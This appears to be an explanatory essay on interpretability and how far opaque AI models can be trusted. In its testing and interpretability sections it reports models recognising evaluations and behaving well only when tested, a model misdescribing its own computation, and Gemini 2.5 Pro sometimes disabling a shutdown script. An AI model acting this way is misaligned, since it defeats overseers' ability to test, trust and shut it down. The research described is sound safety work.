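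With the numbers in this order, only a few frequencies stand out. The network appears to turn multiplication into addition and then add by rotation, as Nanda and colleagues' network does. If this is right, the earlier researchers drew the wrong conclusion from accurate measurements because their tool relied on an order that the network didn't use.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that this can always happen, since every method of observing a network assumes some theory of what there is to find. People have also had to revise claims about single neurons, such as the one that responds to both cats and cars.

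### How a language model added 36 and 59

Nanda and colleagues studied a network with one task, and they did much of the analysis by hand. LLMs do many tasks, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for dealing with these difficulties, and a study that applied the method to one of the company's own models.

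In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model that imitates its neurons using 30 million units called features, and traced these features rather than the neurons themselves. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to something people can name, such as Texas or numbers that end in 6.

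The replacement doesn't exactly match the original, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without trying to explain them. They then draw a graph of how the features influence one another and the answer, remove the weaker connections, and group related features by hand. The graph is a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they test it by changing activations in the original model.

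To see how the model adds two-digit numbers, Lindsey and colleagues recorded the features' activity on 10,000 sums, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, the first path estimates the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The second path computes only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

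When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school. The graph for 95 in this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so it did not support the model's account. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a separate process. If so, the model's account is only another mechanism hypothesis, and in this case probably a false one.

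The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, the year of that volume, and the feature was active just before the model predicted the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the feature had the predicted effect in a setting quite unlike the one where they found it. The researchers don't yet know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

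### Texas, California and a rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap with a question about geography. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. It might have memorised this from a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas became less active, while those for naming a capital hardly changed. They then suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, taken from a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it uses the state to find the capital. But the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have both routes to the answer.

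In another case, the researchers found that the model can choose a rhyme before it starts the line. They had expected it to do so only at the end of the line, since a language model produces one token at a time. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a word of their own choosing, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for rhymes chosen in advance in only about half the poems they investigated, perhaps because the model does not always choose its rhymes in advance or because the replacement model lacks features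 for some words.

### How much of the model the method reaches

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. This doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of the model. They chose successful cases to publish, and even for these they say that they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the gaps come from the method. In one example, the model gives the opposite of "small" in several languages, and an important step seems to work by changing where the model directs its attention. The graphs can't show this, because they treat attention as fixed.

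The intervention results also need careful interpretation. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. A feature that has an effect at that strength may do little in ordinary use. The intervention method also guarantees that some effects inside the model will agree with the graph, so those effects are not evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin". They also labeled the features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit their interpretation to the results.

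Other groups have taken up the method, and Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. A free tool called *circuit-tracer* draws the graphs for any model that has suitable replacement parts, and lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. People who did not build such a model can now form and test hypotheses about its mechanism in the same way as its developers.

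## The view that trust does not need knowledge of the mechanism

Lindsey and colleagues put a lot of work into finding out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on its sums could check all 10,000 of them. Reliabilist philosophers think such evidence can justify believing a system's results, even if nobody knows how the system produces them. People can also learn something about a network from general laws of training before anyone has looked inside it. But an LLM does far more than add, and nobody can check its answers to everything people might ask.

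### Steps that nobody can check

The philosopher Paul Humphreys used the term epistemic opacity in his work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing all of this.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read the definition as about the steps of an argument. To justify a result by following the process, a person would need access to every step and enough time to check them all. They say that someone who understands a computer's basic circuits could do this for a program that prints "hello world". No one could do it for an LLM. A model with a billion weights does roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each token, and checking them at one per second would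 take more than 60 years.

Humphreys thought we had to accept opacity to gain speed. In 2004 he concluded that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" (quoted in the slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*). Durán and Formanek report that Julian Newman disagreed. He considered opacity a symptom of bad software engineering and argued that people can find and correct errors in a well-built program because it consists of separate modules. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, since engineers deliberately hide the details of one part from people working on another.

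Newman's point works better for compilers than for LLMs. Nobody follows the billions of operations that a compiler carries out on a large program, so its run is opaque in Humphreys's sense. But if one step looks wrong, developers can compare it with the rule someone wrote for it. With an LLM, they can confirm that the arithmetic in a step is correct and still not know what the step is for.

### A process with a good record

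Durán and Formanek call their answer computational reliabilism. They adapt it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, the process is a reliable computer simulation. Goldman illustrated his view with an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too.

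People often run a simulation because they can't observe the result directly, so they can't always count how many of its results were true. Durán and Formanek therefore list four other sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result
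- the history of successes and failures with the same techniques
- expert knowledge

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own and verification and validation much stronger, but they accept that climate scientists have to rely more on expertise because validation data are scarce.

Their example of robustness is a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, while the other divided the map into cells and modelled travel between them. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second, 5% to 10% more of the population fell ill. The researchers attributed this to its less detailed model of who meets whom. The agreement is a good reason to trust the timing, though both simulations started from the same conditions, so a mistake in those conditions would have affected both.

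A simple reliabilist requires a process to be reliable, but doesn't require people to know that it is. Durán and Formanek also require reasons to believe it is reliable, because scientists have to defend their methods. For example, if a simulation depends on random numbers and the generator produces numbers that aren't random, nobody should trust the results. So each source of reliability needs its own reasons, and those reasons may need further reasons. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

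Schmidt and Blatt add in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) that people can judge reliability only by considering who uses the system and what is at stake. They think this usually requires institutions that divide the work of checking. That seems right for LLMs, since most users can't run thousands of tests and have to rely on someone who has.

Another dispute is over who can take responsibility for an opaque system. Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their work, and that nobody can take appropriate responsibility for the workings of opaque AI. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, accepts that science needs such trust but says that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity. Scientists rely on colleagues whose brains they can't inspect, but they can question those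 colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, which suggests that questioning an LLM is a poor substitute.

### A face classifier that scored 95%

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He groups the evidence for reliability into technical performance, connection to scientific knowledge, and acceptance by communities that debate and test the system. Connection to scientific knowledge matters most in his main example, a network that scored very well but that he thinks nobody should believe.

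In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. About 1,120 of the photos showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed convicted criminals or suspects wanted by the police. The network's AUC was 0.954, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would rate the criminal's photo as more likely to show a criminal about 95% of the time. Durán treats this figure as 95% accuracy, which isn't quite the same. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

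Durán argues that this gives no one a reason to believe that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to what researchers know about these. Showing which facial measurements the network used would not help, because the problem is whether those measurements have anything to do with crime.

His conclusion is sound, but his definition doesn't clearly support it. If an algorithm is reliable when its outputs are true most of the time, someone could say that this network is reliable and that Durán merely dislikes its subject. A better answer is that the network's performance on these photos doesn't carry over to other people. Suppose it correctly classified 95% of each group, and the police ran it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 had convictions. It would flag 95 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so about five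 in six of the people it flagged would have no conviction.

Durán himself says that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Watson had some success in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors considered best.

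### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Scientists also use networks to learn about the world, and Sullivan (2022) asks in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* whether opacity prevents this. One of her cases is a model that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other conditions more accurately than its competitors but is harder to interpret. She argues that the limit on understanding in such cases is "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

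A network that detects skin cancer from photos of moles may be as opaque as Wu and Zhang's. But doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about faces and crime. People can therefore learn something about skin cancer from the mole network, while Wu and Zhang's network can show them only that two sets of photos differ.

Sullivan's argument still requires people to know roughly what the network responds to, though perhaps not how it combines millions of numbers to do so. For example, doctors often place a ruler beside a mole that worries them. If the network had learned to detect rulers, medical knowledge about moles would no longer support its answers. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan says that the more serious the consequences of a mistake, the more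 people need both outside validation and transparency about the model.

Other philosophers accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding but reject it for the kind that involves explaining a phenomenon. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) describes Sullivan as holding that a model gives only a how-possibly explanation until researchers reduce the link uncertainty. This resembles Craver's distinction between how something could work and how it does, but here the explanation is of the phenomenon the model is used to study, such as a disease. A scientist could use a model to discover what causes diabetes without learning what algorithm the model follows.

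### What 10,000 clean tests can show

A tester can calculate how much a run of successes proves. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and the tester picks *n* uses at random. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If there are no failures, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline rate satisfies

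(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.0003, or 300 in a million. It may be far lower, but the tests don't show that. If people ask a model 100 million questions a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. One failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the upper bound to about 470 in a million.

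This may be good enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes. But in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing can't establish the very low failure rates needed for software that keeps aircraft in the air. A typical target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years. With 1,000 computers running at once, they would still need more than 340 years.

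Having separate teams write two versions of the program, so that both would have to fail together, avoids this only if engineers know how often that would happen. If each version fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million uses. But the two teams may have overlooked the same difficult case. If one version fails in a tenth of the cases where the other does, they fail together once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 times as often. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers can't simply assume independence, and that showing it by experiment would again take far too many tests.

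A proof can cover every input, so people who need very low failure rates want one. LLMs have no full specification to prove anything against, so the limits of testing matter even more for them.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the system's actual uses, which they seldom are. Testers spent six years of processor time on CompCert, but even that could give a failure rate only for the sort of random programs they generated. Users keep finding new things to ask an LLM, which a sample from last year may leave out.

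A more awkward problem is that some LLMs can recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, discusses an example. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action.

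Researchers at Anthropic then recorded the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted one set from the other. This gave them a direction in the activations associated with being in a test. They subtracted this direction while the model ran, to make it less inclined to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, which shows that nobody should have relied on the original result. The 8% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations, because the tests put the model in situations where misbehaviour is likely, and changing its activations may have had other effects.

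OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had run into the same problem that September. After they gave OpenAI's model o3 extra training against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking a rule, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They cautioned that the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which could explain some of the fall.

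Even a large number of tests can provide little evidence if the model recognises most of them as tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only 100 of them provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in use is then 3/100, or 3%, instead of 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Testers who don't know how many tests the model recognised can't calculate this bound.

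A reliabilist can answer that none of this counts against reliabilism. Durán describes reliability as a propensity, meaning how a system would usually perform over an appropriate range of cases, not just how well it has performed so far. Tests that the model recognises as tests don't cover that range. Durán and Formanek would also say that a test must be reliable before it can show that something else is reliable. On this view, the remedy is better tests, perhaps using samples of real conversations, which the model is less likely to treat as tests.

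This is a fair reply, but it makes the position depend more on the model's internals than it first appears to. Anthropic's researchers used the model's activations to check whether its behaviour in tests was good evidence. They didn't need to know how the model recognises tests or then decides what to do, because one direction in the activations was enough to show that the tests had gone wrong.

### Interpretability without a full explanation

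Neel Nanda, who led the study of the network that adds by rotation, now runs the DeepMind team. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he says that the field's ambitious reverse engineering was useless in the Sonnet 4.5 case and that a simple subtraction worked. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

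Much of the disappointment of his team at DeepMind came from sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, related to Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model, that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features. At first, the researchers measured how closely the features reproduced the original activations and how few features this took. These measures improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful for anything.

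Researchers learned more when they tried using the features for specific tasks. They had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods usually work better. Sparse autoencoders do help researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

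The team now recommends checking research against a "proxy task", a measurable task on a current model that stands in for the researchers' eventual goal. Some projects start from such a task, while in others researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, such as two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything useful. The team also recommends trying the easiest methods first. In one experiment, when Gemini 2.5 Pro learned partway through a series of maths problems that it would soon shut down, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, and the model appeared confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

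The researchers tested a hypothesis by changing one thing and saw the result they expected. They could then predict and control the behaviour without examining any activations. They still don't know how the model resolves a conflict between two instructions, and they might need to find out if it resisted when the instructions were clear.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further than DeepMind's team. They say that years of effort in mechanistic interpretability have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption. "Failed" seems too strong, because Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Texas and California did reveal something about how a model finds a state's capital. The criticism is fairer if it means that such discoveries have rarely helped anyone decide whether to trust a model.

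A reader of DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who demand early results will miss such discoveries. The team concedes this may be true. Its members disagree about how much basic research the field needs, and they say some people should continue with it. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector could score perfectly on one by detecting when a model writes "I should lie now", but miss every lie the model doesn't announce.

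### Steam engines and alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He said in his speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made advances in fields such as metallurgy and glassmaking, but said they had also believed they could turn other metals into gold. He thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect people's health care. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a common way to speed up training. He said that everyone knew it worked, but he saw little evidence for the standard explanation of why.

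Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He said engineers have usually built things first and understood them later, as with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He added that researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years because the theory was weak, despite plenty of evidence that they worked.

LeCun had the history right. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of the greatest work an engine could get from heat in 1824. In modern form, Carnot's result is that the share of heat an engine turns into work can't exceed

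1 − T_cold / T_hot

where the temperatures are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, this is 1 − 313/423, or 26%. Nobody needs to know how the engine's valves and pistons are arranged to work this out.

But the comparison helps LLM developers less than LeCun suggested. Although Newcomen had no theory of heat, he knew his engine's mechanism because he had designed every valve and could say what each one did. If the engine stopped, he could look for the part that had failed. LLM developers lack an established theory of training, and they mostly don't know the model's mechanism either. Rahimi's complaint about batch normalisation also still holds despite LeCun's reply, since a method can work well even when the usual explanation of it is wrong.

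### What is already lawful in training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take up the steam-engine comparison, and still describe the training of large models as "more alchemy than science". But they believe a theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, it would make numerical predictions about how a system changes, mostly about overall quantities, such as a network's loss, rather than individual weights.

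They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step, and conclude that the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity. Humphreys's definition of opacity also covers this complexity, because a process is still opaque if nobody can survey the complete record of it.

Some of the evidence for a theory comes from simplified networks that people can analyse exactly. For example, if we remove the fixed function *f* from every neuron, we can often calculate how the network will learn, and it tends to pick up the strongest patterns in the data first. Other results come from imagining networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer, much as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many particles. One of these results lets developers find a good training step size on a small network and use it on a large one, provided they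 scale certain settings correctly.

The best-known regularities are scaling laws. Within a family of similar networks, the loss on new data falls along a predictable curve as the network grows:

L ≈ a · N^(−α)

Here *N* is the number of weights, and researchers fit the constants *a* and *α* to smaller networks. If *α* were 0.08, every tenfold increase in size would reduce the loss by about 17%. The loss follows similar curves as data and computation increase. Developers can use these curves to decide how large a model to train before they spend the money. Simon and colleagues say no one can yet explain why the loss follows such curves or reliably predict *α*.

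Researchers understand another law better, and we can derive part of it from the update rule. Suppose a network had a single weight *w* and its loss were L = ½sw², where *s* measures how sharply the loss curves. The slope is then *sw*, so each update with step size η changes the weight like this:

w ← w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

The weight shrinks towards zero, where the loss is lowest, only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1. Since *s* and η are positive, this means that *s* must be less than 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Starting from *w* = 1, the weight behaves as follows on either side of it:

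| Update | s = 15 | s = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | −0.125 | −3.375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 5.0625 |

A real network has many weights, so researchers measure its sharpness in the direction where the loss curves most. When they train typical networks on all the data at once, the sharpness rises to about the stability limit, 2/η, and then hovers there without training going out of control. Researchers call this the edge of stability. As the weights swing more widely, they move towards a region where the loss curves less, and the swings shrink again. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. Developers usually train LLMs on small batches of data with more complicated update rules, and the theory for these is less complete.

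### What such laws leave out

A law of this kind can be correct and well tested without revealing which algorithm a particular network has learned. Networks A and B, the two small networks for exclusive-or, have practically the same loss on the four inputs. A law that predicted this loss perfectly would apply equally to both, although they follow different procedures. Developers might use a scaling law to predict how well their next model will predict text, but not whether it will add numbers by carrying or by combining an estimate with the last digit.

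An overall measure can also stay flat while the mechanism changes. In Nanda and colleagues' network, accuracy on new pairs stayed flat for most of the time that the network was switching to rotation.

With Carnot's formula, an engineer could tell that an engine was wasting heat, but had to open it up to find the leaking valve. Simon and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own theory, learning mechanics. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and say that it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They hope it will explain how mechanisms form during training and give exact definitions of words such as "feature", which interpretability researchers now use rather loosely.

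## Does a trained network have one mechanism or many?

A researcher can tell procedure A for exclusive-or from procedure B by changing a hidden unit. But if several incompatible procedures fitted the results of every such test, it would be unclear what a claim about the network's mechanism described. Researchers have found small networks for which thousands of explanations pass standard tests, and have proved that almost any explanation will pass if the rules are loose enough.

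### Adding by rotation and adding by averaging

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some of the transformers used the rotation procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, but others used a different one. Both procedures start by placing the numbers around a circle. Rotation, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, then adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. The other procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues call it the pizza because this point lies inside the circle, like a topping.

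School trigonometry shows why the halfway point is enough. If the two numbers have angles *x* and *y*, then

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · sin((x + y)/2)

Halving both sums gives the coordinates of the halfway point. It lies on the line through the centre at angle (x + y)/2, and its distance from the centre is the size of cos((x − y)/2). On a clock with 7 hours, the halfway point between 3 and 5 is at 205.7°, and the one between 0 and 1 is opposite it, at 25.7°. Both pairs add up to 1, since 8 wraps around to 1 on this clock, and every pair that adds up to 1 has its halfway point on this same line. To add two numbers, a network therefore only has to find which line their halfway point is on.

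It can do this by doubling the angle, since twice 25.7° and twice 205.7° are the same direction, 51.4°, which is the angle for 1. It doesn't need to multiply, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Both are 1 at 0°, 0 at 45° and −1 at 90°. The bars mean ignoring any minus sign, which a pair of simple neurons can do.

With a single frequency *k*, the two procedures give a possible answer *c* these scores:

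clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The pizza's score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For pairs that add up to 1 on the 7-hour clock, with *k* = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm performs worst when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't use the midpoint to tell a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

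### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they held constant, so that it couldn't use attention to multiply. Both learned the task, and the two procedures predict several differences between the transformers.

One test compares how small changes to each number's representation affect the network's scores. In 3 + 5, adding 0.1 to either number raises the result by 0.1. In 3 × 5, adding 0.1 to the 3 raises the result by 0.5, while adding 0.1 to the 5 raises it by 0.3. The pizza begins by averaging the two representations, so changes to either should have the same effect. The clock multiplies them, so the effects should generally differ. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other.

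Zhong and colleagues also tested for the extra factor in the pizza's score. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference, then divided this by how much it varied over all pairs. The ratio should be near 0 if the difference determines the score, and near 1 if it has no effect. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other.

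They also removed everything from the number representations except one circle. The suspected pizza network then got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers being added, as the formula predicts. For a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles, the network got 91.4% of sums right, because each circle works at some differences where the others fail. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

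This is strong evidence that the two networks add differently. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, the trained networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. Some networks may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Many used neither in a recognisable form, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers had arranged the numbers in circles.

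A finding about one network may therefore not hold for others trained on the same task. But the results are no reason to doubt claims about a single network, because the tests could tell the two procedures apart. Even a network that mixes the two procedures has a definite mechanism, which is the mixture.

### One description that covers both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be identified from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum on a 12-hour clock leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second narrows it to 3, 7 or 11, so the answer must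 be 7.

A clock with 59 hours has no such exact groups, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron in the first layer responds when the answer is in a certain group of numbers, which are neighbours when counting round the clock in steps of a certain size. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and the network outputs the number that their combined responses support most strongly.

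Under the proposal, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours. The clocks, pizzas and simpler networks trained to test this matched the prediction. In the simpler networks, replacing every neuron with a fitted wave did not reduce accuracy. In transformers, the later layers needed a second kind of wave.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard way of searching a network of roads, which programmers can implement with different data structures and so with very different machine code. In the same way, the clock and the pizza can be different procedures that implement the same abstract algorithm. The abstract description is more useful for predicting how many frequencies a new network will use. To predict which sums a network will get wrong after it loses a circle, people need to know which procedure it follows.

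### Counting the explanations that fit

Several explanations of the same network are harder to accept when they contradict each other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Their networks were small enough for a computer to test essentially every candidate explanation.

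One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first tested every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. A circuit passed if it still gave the right answers when they removed everything else. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a successful circuit as a logical operation. They found 85 successful circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, which makes more than 45,000 explanations.

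One neuron can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are. If we count anything above 0.3 as "yes", the neuron detects that at least one input is on, but if we raise the threshold to 0.7, it detects that both are. Either reading fits the activations, and it passes if it is consistent with the readings of the other neurons.

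Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures for exclusive-or and searching for neurons that could correspond to each procedure's intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped activations between runs and checked whether the network's answer changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each procedure.

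As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. Training may have a similar effect on LLMs, which learn a huge number of tasks, but nobody has shown that it does.

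Some of these explanations are probably not real rivals. A network may contain two copies of a procedure, each of which will pass if a researcher removes the other, and it would be odd to ask which copy is the true mechanism. A more worrying result is that two different procedures passed every swap in the same network. However, exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a wrong explanation had few chances to fail.

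### When the map does the work

The swapping test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if the network's activations map to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. If replacing a variable's value with its value from another run changes the algorithm's answer, replacing the corresponding activations should change the network's answer in the same way. Researchers measure the share of swaps for which the two answers agree.

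The result depends on which maps they allow. A map can assign each variable to particular neurons. A linear map can instead assign it to a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction rules out more complicated maps, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. Their proof makes these assumptions:

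- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Each input produces a unique pattern of activations. A complicated enough map can use that pattern to identify the input, compute the algorithm's steps, and then set the activations so that the network gives the required answer. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, but only because the map contains the algorithm.

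Sutter and colleagues also tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. Swapping its value should change the answer to "Kristi". With a complicated map, the swaps worked almost perfectly even in untrained models with random weights. This result goes further than the proof, which applies only to networks that solve the task.

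The map mostly failed when Sutter and colleagues fitted it using one set of names and tested it on another. They also couldn't match every algorithm in practice. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, accuracy for one of three algorithms stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, probably because their map wasn't powerful enough. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers will find it or that it will work on new data.

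### The rock and the wall

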